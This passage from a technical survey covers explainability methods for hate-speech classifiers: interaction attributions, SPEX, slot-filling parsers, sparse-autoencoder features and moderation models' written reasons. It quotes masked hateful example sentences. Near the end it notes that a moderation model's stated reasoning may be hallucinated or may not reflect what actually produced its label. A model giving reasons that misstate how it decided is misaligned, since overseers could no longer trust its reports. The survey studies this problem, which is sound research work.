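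A phrase can be longer than three words, but grammar determines which words it groups together. In "[IDENTITY] are scum", the smallest phrase containing both the subject and the insult is the whole sentence. If the insult and its target are in different sentences, no phrase contains both unless the method treats the whole post as a single phrase. The parser may also produce a poor tree for posts with missing punctuation or unusual grammar.

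Ballestero Ribó (2025), in *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, a master's thesis, tested one such method on HateXplain. Integrated Directional Gradients follows the same path as integrated gradients. At each step, it measures how strongly the classifier's output responds when all the words of a phrase move together. It follows from the definition that the average response for a phrase *S* is

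*g*(*S*) = Σ IG(*i*) / ‖*z*(*S*)‖,

where the sum runs over the words in *S*, IG(*i*) is the integrated-gradients score of word *i*, and ‖*z*(*S*)‖ is the combined distance that the phrase's vectors have moved. The method divides the absolute value of *g*(*S*) by the total for all phrases and single words, which gives the phrase's "dividend". The importance of a phrase is its own dividend plus the dividends of all the smaller phrases and words inside it.

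A phrase score in this method doesn't measure an interaction, because the formula uses only the classifier's word scores from integrated gradients. In both A and B, "hate" scores 0.5 and the identity term scores 0.4. If each word moves a distance of 1, the phrase "hate [IDENTITY]" gets 0.9/√2 = 0.64 in both. The dividends are then 0.33 for "hate", 0.26 for the identity term and 0.41 for the phrase, so the phrase gets a large score even in B, which has no interaction. The method also can't distinguish a classifier that needs two insults from one for which either insult is enough.

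### Can an importance that is never negative show cancellation?

Integrated Directional Gradients requires that importance is never negative and that two non-overlapping groups of words are at least as important together as the sum of their separate importances. Ballestero Ribó defends the first rule by treating importance as the amount of information the classifier uses, which has no direction. The second rule assumes that cooperation between words is "never detrimental", but in "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die", the word "No" cancels the effect of the others.

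Ballestero Ribó multiplies each importance by the sign of *g*(*S*), so that the trees show whether a phrase supports the predicted class (positive) or opposes it (negative). The signs help, but they can be confusing. Suppose a good classifier gives "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die" a 0.9 probability of being harmless. The probability is 0.1 without "No" and 1 with the rest masked instead. If the words after "No" count as one unit, the tree gives +0.41 to "No", −0.51 to the rest and −1 to the whole sentence. The −1 marks the sentence as the strongest possible evidence against the harmless class, even though the classifier predicted that class.

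The score is negative because the sentence is slightly less likely to be harmless than a blank text, and the method always gives a whole sentence a score of size 1. The tree shows that "No" and the other words have opposite effects, but word scores would show that too. The tree doesn't show that "No" has an effect only when there is a threat for it to cancel.

One example in the thesis is a post made up of a racist phrase followed by "is so cutie", which the classifier correctly labelled hateful with 97% confidence. In the tree, "cutie" supports that label but "is so cutie" opposes it. Ballestero Ribó takes this as a sign that the tree captures context beyond the single words. But under the method's formula, a phrase's score has the same sign as the sum of its words' scores. "Is so cutie" opposes the label because the negative scores of "is" and "so" outweigh the positive score of "cutie",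 so the tree doesn't show that the classifier interpreted "cutie" differently in context.

### The test on HateXplain

For the test, Ballestero Ribó removed the offensive class from HateXplain, leaving 13,749 posts labelled hateful or normal. A BERT classifier trained on most of them labelled 90.3% of the 1,376 test posts correctly. Ballestero Ribó then compared the explanations on posts the classifier had labelled correctly. Agreement with annotators is measured by AUPRC on hateful posts only, and higher values are better in every column.

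| Explanation | Agreement with annotators | Comprehensiveness area | Rationale sufficiency area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Directional Gradients, words | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients, words | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| SHAP, words | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Directional Gradients, phrases | not measured | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Of the three methods for scoring words, the one that agreed best with the annotators did worst on both measures of faithfulness. An auditor who chose a method because its highlights looked right would have chosen the least faithful one. The phrase scores seem to fix this, since they match SHAP on comprehensiveness and almost match it on rationale sufficiency. Ballestero Ribó concludes that they capture the classifier's behaviour better than the method's word scores do.

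The areas don't support that conclusion, because they depend on how an explanation spreads its scores. Ballestero Ribó scales the scores so their absolute values add up to 1, removes words whose score reaches a threshold, and averages the fall in probability over every threshold from 0 to 1. Suppose ten words matter equally and removing all of them lowers the probability by 0.9. Each word has a score of 0.1, so the test removes them only at thresholds up to 0.1, and the area is 0.09. A less complete explanation that puts its entire score on one word gets a larger area, 0.20. Removing that word lowers the probability by only 0.2, but the test removes it at every threshold.

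The test favours phrases over words. A level of the tree with three phrases splits the total score three ways instead of 23, so each phrase stays above higher thresholds than a single word would, and removing one deletes several words. At the top of the tree, the only item is the whole post, which the test deletes at every threshold, so any method would do well there.

Ballestero Ribó recognised that long phrases inflate the results and gave less weight to levels with longer phrases and to levels that few trees reach. This reduces the influence of the inflated levels but doesn't correct their values, so the phrase score of 0.13 isn't comparable with the same method's word score of 0.08 or with SHAP's 0.13. A better comparison would sum the SHAP scores of the words in each phrase and run the totals through the same test. If these totals did as well, the advantage would come from deleting phrases,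 not from Integrated Directional Gradients.

### Pairs

Pairwise methods don't need words to be adjacent or in the same phrase, so they can connect "stupid" in one sentence with [IDENTITY] in the next. Integrated Hessians extends integrated gradients to pairs by measuring how the classifier's response to one word changes as another word's vector changes. Shapley interactions instead mask words and average a pair's interaction over different selections of the other words.

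Without the averaging, each pair's interaction is measured with all the other words visible. Measuring every pair in a 23-token post then takes only 277 scores: one for the full post, 23 with one word masked and 253 with two masked. But this can miss important pairs. If the post also contains an insult that triggers the flag by itself, masking "hate" and the identity term changes nothing, so their interaction appears to be zero. Averaging over other selections of words reveals the interaction because the insult is masked in some of them.

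Explanations that score only words and pairs also misrepresent larger combinations. Suppose a classifier scores "[IDENTITY] lives do not matter" at 0.9 if [IDENTITY], "not" and "matter" are all visible, and at 0 otherwise. The best-fitting explanation of this kind, with every masked version weighted equally, assigns −0.225 to each of these words and +0.45 to each pair of them, although no word or pair has any effect unless all three words are visible. This explanation spreads a three-word interaction over smaller groups, just as Shapley values spread a two-word interaction over single words.

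The loss is still smaller than with word scores. For this classifier, scoring pairs raises *R*², the share of the variation in masked scores that an explanation predicts, from 0.43 to 0.86. If five words are needed, as they might be in "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die", scoring pairs raises it from 0.16 to only 0.48.

### SPEX and arbitrary groups

Faith-Shap, by Tsai and colleagues, extends the same idea to groups of any size. It fits a surrogate model with a term for every group up to the chosen size, and gives most weight to versions of the text in which nearly all or nearly none of the words are visible. A related method, Faith-Banzhaf, weights all versions equally. For a 23-token post, a surrogate with all words, pairs and triples has 2,048 terms, including a constant. With groups of up to five words, it has 44,552. For longer texts, even the triples soon become too numerous to handle.

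SPEX, by Kang and colleagues, avoids listing all the groups. It assumes that only a few of them matter and that these contain few words. It also writes the classifier's score in an unusual form. Let *s* be +1 if "hate" is visible and −1 if it is masked, and let *t* be the same for the identity term. Classifier A's score is then

0.3 + 0.25*s* + 0.2*t* + 0.15*st*.

In B the last term is zero. A pair's coefficient is a quarter of its interaction, so 0.15 corresponds to the 0.6 in A. Any function of the masks can be written this way, with one coefficient for each group of words. A Fourier transform calculates the coefficients from the scores. SPEX finds the large coefficients without calculating the rest. With the settings Kang and colleagues used, it works as follows on a 23-token post.

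1. The masks follow a pattern. SPEX sets up eight switches, each connected to a random selection of the words. Flipping a switch hides its visible words and reveals its hidden ones. The eight switches have 256 combined settings, which give 256 masked versions for the classifier to score.

2. A Fourier transform of those 256 scores gives 256 sums. Each sum adds up the coefficients of about 32,768 groups that respond to the switches in the same way. Because few groups matter, many sums contain only one large coefficient.

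3. To find out which group it belongs to, SPEX repeats the 256 queries with an additional fixed set of words flipped each time. A group's coefficient changes sign if an odd number of its words are in that set. After 27 such sets, the sequence of signs identifies the group, much as a barcode identifies a product. SPEX takes the sets from an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. It can therefore tolerate a few wrong signs caused by the many small coefficients in the same sum. The setting is meant for groups of up to about five words.

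4. SPEX does all this with three different collections of switches. Once it has identified a group, it subtracts the group's coefficient from the other sums that contain it. Some of those sums then have only one large coefficient left, which SPEX can identify in turn. It continues until it finds no more groups.

5. The coefficients it has found form the surrogate model, which predicts the classifier's score for any mask.

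Each of the three collections has 256 settings, and each setting has 28 versions (one without extra flips), for a total of 21,504 queries, or about 0.25% of the 8.4 million possible masks.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier using 160 film reviews, 20 in each of eight length groups. The table shows *R*² for five of the groups. The columns for pairs and triples come from Faith-Banzhaf, which they could run only on the shorter reviews.

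| Words in the review | LIME | Words and pairs | Words, pairs and triples | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 32–63 | 0.67 | 0.90 | – | 0.93 |
| 256–511 | 0.62 | – | – | 0.76 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | – | – | 0.71 |

For texts as long as a typical HateXplain post, SPEX clearly beats LIME, but fitting all the triples directly works just as well. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that listing the groups is feasible for short texts. SPEX is more useful for long comments, where the alternatives either ignore interactions or take too long. The comparison is less fair to Faith-Shap, because the test masks each word with the same probability, which suits Faith-Banzhaf's equal weighting of all masks better. Faith-Shap reached 0.95 with triples on reviews of 16 to 31 words.

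The gap was wider in question answering, where a language model often has to combine several facts. On questions with 8 to 15 sentences of background text, each treated as one unit, *R*² was 0.87 for SPEX and 0.38 for LIME. The main tests used sentiment and question answering, and none used a toxicity classifier. SPEX can fail if a classifier's score depends on very many groups of words, so its success on reviews doesn't guarantee success on hate speech.

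Kang and colleagues checked such an explanation in a small case study. They gave language models a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track. Llama 3.2 usually answered as if this were the original puzzle and was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the puzzle's last sentence, which mentions that pulling the lever may be a strain. When the researchers deleted that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%, although the sentence should have made the right answer easier.

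### ProxySPEX and the number of queries

Over 20,000 queries per post is still far too many for a moderation system, and expensive even for an auditor if the classifier is a large language model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number to about a tenth in *ProxySPEX* without making the explanations less faithful. They noticed that important groups tend to contain smaller important groups. If a group of three words has a large coefficient, the pairs inside it usually do too. In 20 sentiment examples and 20 image-captioning examples, this held for more than 80% of the smaller groups they checked.

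Part of this pattern may come from writing the function in Fourier form. A classifier that flags a text only when five particular words all appear has one interaction in the ordinary sense, but in Fourier form all 31 groups that can be made from those words have coefficients of the same size. The pattern is useful for the search wherever it comes from.

ProxySPEX scores randomly masked versions of the text and trains gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that correct one another's errors, to predict the scores. A tree might first check whether "hate" is visible and, if so, whether the identity term is too, so one path can represent a combination of words. The method then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the accuracy of the full set.

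ProxySPEX reduces running time by less than it reduces queries, because training the trees also takes time. It was about three times as fast as SPEX for the small sentiment classifier and about five times as fast for a larger image model. Butler and colleagues set their maximum number of queries in proportion to the length of the text multiplied by its logarithm, which would be about 830 queries for a 23-token post. But their sentiment reviews had between 256 and 512 words, so it isn't clear that 830 would be enough for a short post. Like Kang and colleagues, they ran their main tests on tasks other than toxicity.

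### How much of the score comes from interactions

In film reviews of 16 to 31 words, the best additive surrogate explained 75% of the variance in one classifier's masked scores. Pairs added 18 percentage points and triples another 5. Interactions therefore accounted for about a quarter of the variance, and most of that came from pairs. In reviews with more than 1,000 words, the additive surrogate explained 59%.

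None of the studies described here measured this share for a toxicity classifier, and the film-review results are a poor guide to it. A classifier that reacts to slurs could be almost additive, while one that has learned to connect hostility with a target should have stronger interactions. The share would also vary by sentence. It might be small for "You are just a [SLUR] to me" and large for "[IDENTITY] lives do not matter". An average over a dataset full of slurs would hide the large share in sentences like the second.

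HateCheck would be suitable for such a measurement. Its texts average about nine words, and a nine-word text has only 512 masked versions, so one could calculate the interactions exactly. Doing this for all the texts of up to ten words would take fewer than four million queries in total, which a small classifier can process in a reasonable time. The number of versions doubles with each additional word, reaching 65,536 for a 16-word text, but SPEX could estimate the interactions in the longer texts. Reporting the results separately for negation, counter-speech and the other tests would show where word scores are adequate.

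Most masked versions would still be unlike real posts, and the share would still depend on whether the explanation concerns probabilities or log odds, as in Kang and colleagues' sentiment tests.

### Whether people can read the result

A surrogate model can predict a classifier very well and still be useless to a moderator. For reviews of 16 to 31 words, SPEX produced about 209 terms on average. Each term depends on whether the number of visible words in a group is even or odd, which hardly anyone could interpret directly. The terms can be converted into statements such as "these words together add 0.6", but the conversion multiplies errors in the coefficients, by a factor of 32 for a group of five words. Kang and colleagues concede that reading interactions by hand can be slow and that better visualisations are needed.

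Showing only the strongest interactions would help, but the best form for them is less clear. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes a comparison of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans. The spans come from an algorithm that finds clusters of tokens with strong interactions. Sun and two co-authors applied these formats to the transformer models BERT and BART, with three ways of calculating the scores. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another and whether evidence supports a claim.

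Each format was given the same number of distinct words to make the comparison fair. When the explanation's words were removed, the label changed most often with single tokens in seven of twelve comparisons and with token pairs in the other five. Spans never came first, probably because they include words that make a phrase readable but don't affect the classifier. When only the explanation's words were kept, spans preserved the label best in seven comparisons. Spans also agreed with human annotations more than single tokens did.

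Sun and colleagues estimated how useful the explanations were by training a second neural network, called a simulator, to predict the first model's labels with the help of each format. Spans helped most in nine of twelve comparisons, by up to 7.9 points of F1. Studies have found that results from such simulators correlate with human judgments, but they don't account for people getting tired or losing track of overlapping pairs. Sun and colleagues also measured how concentrated the scores were, assuming that people find a few large scores easier to understand than many similar ones. Spans and single tokens did about equally well on this measure, and token pairs did worse.

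These results apply only partly to toxicity. Each example in the study had two parts, such as a claim and its evidence, and the explanations linked words in one part to words in the other. A post has no such division, so the algorithm would have to decide which words belong on each side. The faithfulness tests also treated a pair or a span as a plain set of words, as the earlier publication of the comparison acknowledges (*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, 2024). An explanation could connect the wrong words and get the same score, as long as it contained the right ones.

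Another way to make interactions readable is to describe each word's role in the decision. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares the effect a feature has alone with its effect when all the other features are present, and uses the comparison to place the feature in one of six categories. A feature can be inactive, independent of the others ("standalone"), strengthened by them ("amplified"), unnecessary because they have the same effect ("redundant") or switched off by them ("gated"), or its effect can be reversed.

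An interaction score alone doesn't distinguish these roles. The table applies Oh's categories to four invented cases, each of which scores 0 when fully masked.

| Case | The word alone | The rest alone | Full text | Interaction | Role of the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hate" in classifier A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | amplified |
| "hate" in classifier B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | standalone |
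| an insult next to a second insult | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | redundant |
| an insult that the writer quotes and condemns | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | gated |

The last two cases have the same interaction, −0.9, but they differ greatly for a moderator, because one post is abusive twice over and the other is counter-speech that the classifier has recognised. Oh shows the same ambiguity with simple logical rules. Two interchangeable conditions have an interaction of −0.25, and so do a condition and the one that switches it off. In tests on trained models, interaction values alone never separated redundant from gated features, while Oh's method correctly identified redundant features in 74% of cases and gated features in 76%. The categories worked about as well when Oh calculated them from Shapley interactions, so they could be added to existing methods.

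For a post of 23 tokens with a single blank baseline, assigning the categories takes only 48 queries: the full text, the blank text, each word alone and each word removed. From these, an auditor could learn that the identity term is amplified in A but standalone in B, but not which words amplify it. To find those words, Oh measures pairs, but only among the twelve features with the strongest interactions, which reduces the number of pairs from 253 to 66.

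Oh tested the method on tables of data, such as insurance and housing records, where every feature has a value that can be swapped for one from another row. Words have no such natural replacements, so scoring "hate" alone means showing the classifier that word among 22 masks, which is unlike any real post.

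## Classifiers that decide through named parts

Some classifiers are built to decide using parts of a post that a person can name, such as an insult and its target. One component finds the parts, and a separate rule computes the label from them alone, so a report of the parts and the rule is faithful by construction. The report doesn't explain how the first component finds the parts, and that component is usually a neural network as opaque as any other classifier.

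In their survey *Tackling Online Abuse*, Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2019) proposed that an explainable system should point out the abusive language, identify its target and give evidence of the writer's intent.

### A policy as a set of slots

In *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022) took their parts from the kind of rules moderators apply. They translated a hate-speech codebook from the Alan Turing Institute into "intents", which are kinds of violation, and "slots", which are the elements a post must contain to count as that violation. Dehumanisation has three slots: a target, a protected characteristic and a dehumanising comparison. Threats and derogation have the same first two slots, plus a threat or a derogatory opinion respectively. Support for hate crimes needs a "hate entity", such as Hitler, and words of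 support. Another slot, "negative stance", holds words the writer uses to reject a hateful statement.

A parser puts words from the post into the slots. A fixed rule then classifies the post as violating the policy if every slot of at least one intent is filled and the negative-stance slot is empty. The table applies the rule to three posts adapted from the study.

| Post | Target | Protected characteristic | Hostile part | Negative stance | Result |
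|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "[IDENTITY] are parasites" | [IDENTITY] | [IDENTITY] | "are parasites" | – | dehumanisation |
| "Artists are parasites" | "Artists" | – | "are parasites" | – | no violation |
| "It's nonsense to say that [IDENTITY] are nasty" | [IDENTITY] | [IDENTITY] | "are nasty" | "It's nonsense" | no violation |

For "[IDENTITY] are parasites", a highlight might mark exactly the same words that fill the slots. The slots also show that the comparison is aimed at the group and that the group is protected. The classifier doesn't flag "Artists are parasites" because the slot for a protected group is empty. A highlight can't show this because there is no word to mark. In the post about nonsense, the slots show that one part cancels the others.

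The rule also makes the interaction explicit. If any of the three slots for "[IDENTITY] are parasites" is emptied, the post is no longer flagged, so no slot has an effect on its own. Readers can see this from the rule without estimating it from thousands of masked versions of the post. But the slots form a flat list, which doesn't connect an insult to the right group when a post praises one group and insults another, so annotators marked only one opinion per post.

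### How well the parser works

Calabrese and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on labels can be unreliable even when their overall scores match. They trained a RoBERTa classifier five times on the same posts, changing only the random seed. Two of the runs had the same F1, 80.7, but on HateCheck's friendly mentions of groups, such as "I love [IDENTITY]", one was right 63% of the time and the other 23%.

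Their dataset, PLEAD, contains 3,535 English posts, a quarter of them harmless. The posts come from an earlier project in which people wrote texts to fool a hate-speech classifier, so they are hard to classify. Most of the harmless posts either fill all but one slot or reject a hateful statement. Three crowdworkers marked the words for each slot. In posts labelled as derogation, the words they chose for the derogatory opinion overlapped by only 46% on average, often because a post contained two insults and either was a valid answer.

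The parser is based on BART, a transformer that generates one text from another. It first generates a list of slots with blanks, then the words for the blanks, and the rule derives the intent from the filled slots. Calabrese and colleagues chose this order because a model that predicted the intent first could then fill the slots to justify it.

The parser's F1 for deciding whether a post is hateful was 74.8, about five points below RoBERTa's. The two systems start from different pre-trained models, so the structure may not be responsible for the whole gap. The parser's explanations were less accurate than its labels. Its F1 for putting the right words into the right slots was 53.0, and only 14% of its parses matched an annotator's exactly.

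The evidence is mixed for Calabrese and colleagues' claim that their parser is more reliable than ordinary classifiers. On test posts altered to mislead classifiers, the parser scored 45.8, while the five RoBERTa runs averaged 49.2. The test may be partly at fault, because it sometimes adds a word that makes a harmless post hateful but still counts the old label as correct.

The guarantee covers how the slots lead to the label, but not whether the slots describe the post correctly. The rule checks only whether a slot is filled. For a post about keeping foxes away from pets' food, the parser gave the target as "apes", a word that isn't in the post. For one about sexually active couples, it wrongly gave "women".

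The parser could also judge the post as a whole and then produce whatever slots lead to the right label. Training slightly encourages this by penalizing lists of slots that imply the wrong intent. The penalty raised F1 from 69.5 to 74.8. If the parser had learned to treat any mention of [IDENTITY] as hateful, the bias would reappear in how it fills the slots, but it would be easier to notice. To flag "I live with two [IDENTITY]", the parser would have to mark some words as a threat, a comparison or a derogatory opinion, and any reader could see that the post contains none.

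### Known parts in new combinations

For slots to work as parts, the parser has to recognise a threat whoever it is aimed at. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*. Compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, is hard to learn from real posts because stereotypes tie certain insults to certain groups. A model that has seen "are terrorists" mostly next to "Muslims" may not recognise the insult next to another group.

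The researchers therefore created U-PLEAD, a synthetic dataset without such ties. They sorted the annotated phrases in PLEAD into groups with similar meanings and wrote a small grammar that combines them. Each target appears equally often with each comparison, threat or opinion, and in each class. For example, 40 groups of protected targets and 20 of comparisons make 800 pairs, each with 16 simple posts. The phrase "are terrorists" also appears in harmless posts, such as those where the writer rejects the statement. Two language models turned the combinations into about 364,000 posts, many of them rather unnatural.

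The cleanest test covered only threats. The researchers trained the language model Gemma-2-9B to mark threatening words, on either PLEAD or a U-PLEAD sample of the same size. The table shows F1 scores for the marked words.

| Training data | Tested on PLEAD | Tested on U-PLEAD |
|---|---|---|
| PLEAD | 73.8 | 56.6 |
| U-PLEAD | 73.0 | 76.1 |

The model trained on PLEAD had seen all the threats in the U-PLEAD test, but it missed many of them in new contexts. It marked "should be shot" in a post that insulted one group but not in a post reporting what "some people believe" about another. The odd style of the synthetic posts may explain part of the drop. Still, training on them hardly hurt performance on the human-written posts, so the difference in style can't be a large obstacle, at least in that direction. The parser's "threat" slot therefore covered something closer to threats in the kind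 of context where PLEAD has them than threats in general.

A second benchmark, TARGET, covers the whole task with about 10,600 synthetic posts in eight tests. Every test includes some phrases that U-PLEAD lacks, so TARGET does not measure new combinations alone. An expert checked 800 of the posts and found the label correct in 76%. The table gives Gemma's F1 for choosing the right intent, with and without slots, and for filling the slots.

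| Training data | Intent, ordinary classifier | Intent, slot parser | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLEAD | 46.2 | 46.9 | 23.0 |
| 75% U-PLEAD, 25% PLEAD | 49.2 | 50.3 | 45.0 |

Balanced training data nearly doubled the accuracy of the slots but improved the labels by only three or four points. One reason is that a parser can reach the right label by failing to find the parts of a post. In one test, every post mentions support for an extremist group or person and rejects it, so all the posts are harmless. Trained on PLEAD alone, the parser labelled 67% of them correctly, with an F1 of 8 for the slots. It had usually failed to find the parts, and a post with empty slots counts as harmless. With the mixed data, F1 for the slots rose to 50, but label accuracy fell to 64%, because a parser that finds the support must also find the rejection to label the post harmless. An ordinary classifier's score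 would not have revealed that many of the correct labels came from missed parts.

The loss in accuracy has shrunk since 2022. On PLEAD's test posts, parsers based on Gemma and Llama came within about two points of the same models trained to output only the intent. Calabrese and colleagues conclude that "explainability no longer comes at the expense of performance". That is fair for accuracy but not for computation, since one pass through the training data took Gemma about 53 minutes with slots and 12 without.

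### The experiment with moderators

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested whether such explanations help moderators. Twenty-five professional moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts from PLEAD: 800 without an explanation, 800 with a description of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tags on the words for the target, the protected characteristic and the hostile part. Across moderators, the order of the conditions varied and each set of 800 posts appeared in all three.

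Human annotators provided the explanations because no parser at the time was accurate enough. To keep the task realistic, the researchers added errors. A tenth of the posts were harmless but had tags or a rule suggesting a violation, and another tenth were hateful but had a wrong explanation.

Moderators took an average of about 18 seconds per post. Tags made them 1.34 seconds faster, or 7.4%, with a standard error of 0.32 seconds. The description of the rule made no difference to their speed. Accuracy didn't change significantly in either condition, even on the posts with wrong explanations, so the moderators don't seem to have trusted the tags blindly. Nine of the 25 moderators were significantly faster with tags and three were slower. All three had seen the tagged posts first and may have needed time to get used to unfamiliar material, since about half of all the moderators said the posts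 differed from their usual ones.

In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the tags. Some added that they still had to read the whole post to understand the tagged words.

The most important comparison missing from the experiment is with plain highlights that have no role names. Without it, we can't tell whether the time saved comes from knowing that [IDENTITY] is the target and "are parasites" the comparison, or merely from having the relevant words marked. The experiment also doesn't test faithfulness, because no classifier produced the tags. It shows how useful a parser with mostly correct slots could be to a moderator. Gemma has since reached an F1 of 70 for the slots on PLEAD, so real tags would contain more errors than the simulated ones.

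### Adjectives as parts

In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025), the named parts are not pieces of the text but adjectives that social scientists selected to describe hate speech and counter-speech. A language model rates how well each adjective fits the post, and a small network computes the label from the ratings. *FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark* (2025) applies the same method to sexism and describes the rating as the probability that the language model's answer starts with an affirmative word.

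The average F1 on five datasets was 0.69, and the method beat the most recent published results on four of them. When Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also gave the classifier a transformer's ordinary vectors, performance rose by another 1.8% on average. But the label can then depend on information that no adjective describes, so the guarantee is lost. Adjectives also describe the post as a whole, so a high rating for a hostile adjective doesn't show who is attacking whom.

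### Sparse features inside a language model

Sparse features are parts that nobody chooses in advance. In the language model Qwen3-1.7B, every layer represents each token as a vector of 2,048 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses it in many unrelated contexts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates the vector *h* as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

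*h* ≈ Σ *a*(*f*) *d*(*f*),

where *d*(*f*) is the fixed pattern of feature *f* and *a*(*f*) is how active the feature is on this token. The dictionary for this model has about 32,000 features, of which at most 50 or 100, depending on the version, can be active on a token. The restriction is meant to make features specialise, so that each responds to one recognisable thing. According to Alibaba Cloud, half a billion tokens were enough to train the autoencoders.

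Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) turns such features into a toxicity classifier. For each of 13 languages, the team took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and recorded which features were active anywhere in each text. A feature's score is

Δ(*f*) = P(*f* active | toxic) − P(*f* active | clean).

A feature that was active in 1,500 of the toxic texts and 100 of the clean ones would score 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70. The team kept between one and ten of the highest-scoring features in a layer. The classifier labels a text toxic if any of these features is active on any of its tokens. The features have no weights, and nothing needs further training. Every flag can be traced to a specific feature and token.

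On 1,000 new English texts, the best layer in each of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B reached an F1 above 0.90. Features selected on English texts also worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic, so they cannot just be detecting English swear words. Selecting the features with a tenth of the data kept about 99% of the performance.

Half of the test texts were toxic, which makes the results look better than they would on a real platform. A classifier that finds 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones has an F1 of 0.90 on such a test. On the comments that Dhara and Sheth used, of which 8% were toxic, more than half of the comments it flagged would be clean.

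The rule flags a text if any selected feature is active, and no other feature can cancel that, so any combination of words has to be captured within a single feature. A single feature can do this because a token's vector also contains information about the words before it. For example, a feature could be active on "scum" in "[IDENTITY] are scum" but not in "pond scum". However, Qwen models process text from left to right, so a token's vector contains nothing about the words that follow. If a selected feature is active on "scum" in "[IDENTITY] are scum", the classifier also flags every longer text that begins with those three words, including "[IDENTITY] are scum, he said, and I walked out". However good the features are, the rule can't flag a hateful statement without also flagging counter-speech that starts by quoting it and condemns it later.

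### What a feature's name is worth

An explanation such as "feature 20,417 was active on the third token" is faithful, but it is useful only if the feature has a name. The Qwen Team deliberately uses the features without naming them. A common way to name a feature is to collect the texts on which it is most active and have a language model summarise what they share. The name is then a hypothesis based on the feature's clearest cases.

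The same report shows how such a hypothesis can fail. It identified features linked to a fault in which Qwen repeats itself endlessly, but these features were just as active in harmless repetition, such as when a user had asked the model to repeat the question. Although the features did separate faulty texts from normal ones, "endless repetition" would have been the wrong name for them.

Toxicity features could easily have this problem. If a group's name appears more often in toxic texts than in clean ones, a feature that detects any mention of the group gets a high score and may end up in the classifier. Someone who read its strongest examples, which would all be abusive, might name it "contempt for [IDENTITY]". HateCheck's pairs can test whether that name is right. The feature should be active on "I hate [IDENTITY]" and inactive on "I love [IDENTITY]" and "I live with two [IDENTITY]". If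 it is active on all three, the name is wrong, and the classifier has the same bias against identity terms as many older ones.

Even a well-tested feature name explains only this classifier's decisions. If a platform instead prompts Qwen to judge a post, Qwen's answer may depend on other features or on information that the autoencoder leaves out.

Accuracy depends on how many features the classifier uses. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several options on toxic texts in five languages, using Gemma 2 models. A weighted sum of all the features reached an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a simple classifier trained on the model's ordinary vectors. But that sum has at least 16,000 terms, too many for a person to check. With only the 10 to 50 features that differed most between toxic and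 clean texts, F1 was 0.75 to 0.80. However, the small sets did better than the full one in the average over all layers and language pairs. The study left out models fine-tuned for the task, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a platform would lose by replacing such a classifier.

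## Written reasons from language models

A language model that moderates posts can explain a decision in a sentence, such as "The post expresses hatred of [IDENTITY], a protected group." Unlike a highlight, this sentence connects the hostile word with its target. A written reason can also supply facts that the post leaves out, such as the slave-trade history behind the sentence about the Atlantic and bubble tea. But the model generates the reason like any other text, one likely token at a time, so the reason may explain well why a post is hateful without accurately describing what produced the label.

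### Policy and post in, reasoning and label out

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of moderation models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how a platform puts its policy in one message and the post in another. The policy contains instructions, definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples, ideally in 400 to 600 tokens. The model first writes its reasoning in a separate channel, at low, medium or high effort. It then outputs the label in the format the policy specifies, which can be a single digit or a record with the label, the rule and a short rationale. The guide's sample rationale is "Content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing." This contains the same parts as the filled slots in Calabrese and colleagues' parser, but gpt-oss-safeguard does not use a fixed rule to compute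 the label from them.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says developers can review the model's reasoning "to understand how the model is reaching its decisions". But the technical report, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), warns that the reasoning can include hallucinated content and language that doesn't reflect the policy, because OpenAI put no direct training pressure on it. A reason that cites a nonexistent rule can't justify the label, even if that reason did lead the model to choose it. *ConsisGuard* (2026) therefore requires that such models' reasons apply the policy and that their decisions follow from those reasons.

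Training does little to make a model describe its own decisions accurately. OpenAI trained an internal predecessor of gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding labels that matched experts' judgments, which favours any reasoning that leads to the right label. NVIDIA trained a moderation model on one-sentence reasons that other language models had generated to explain labels that were already known, according to its *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*. A model trained this way learns to write convincing justifications of correct labels.

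### Before the label or after it

Let *x* be the post, *r* the reason and *y* the label. If the model writes the reason first, the probability of a given reason and label is

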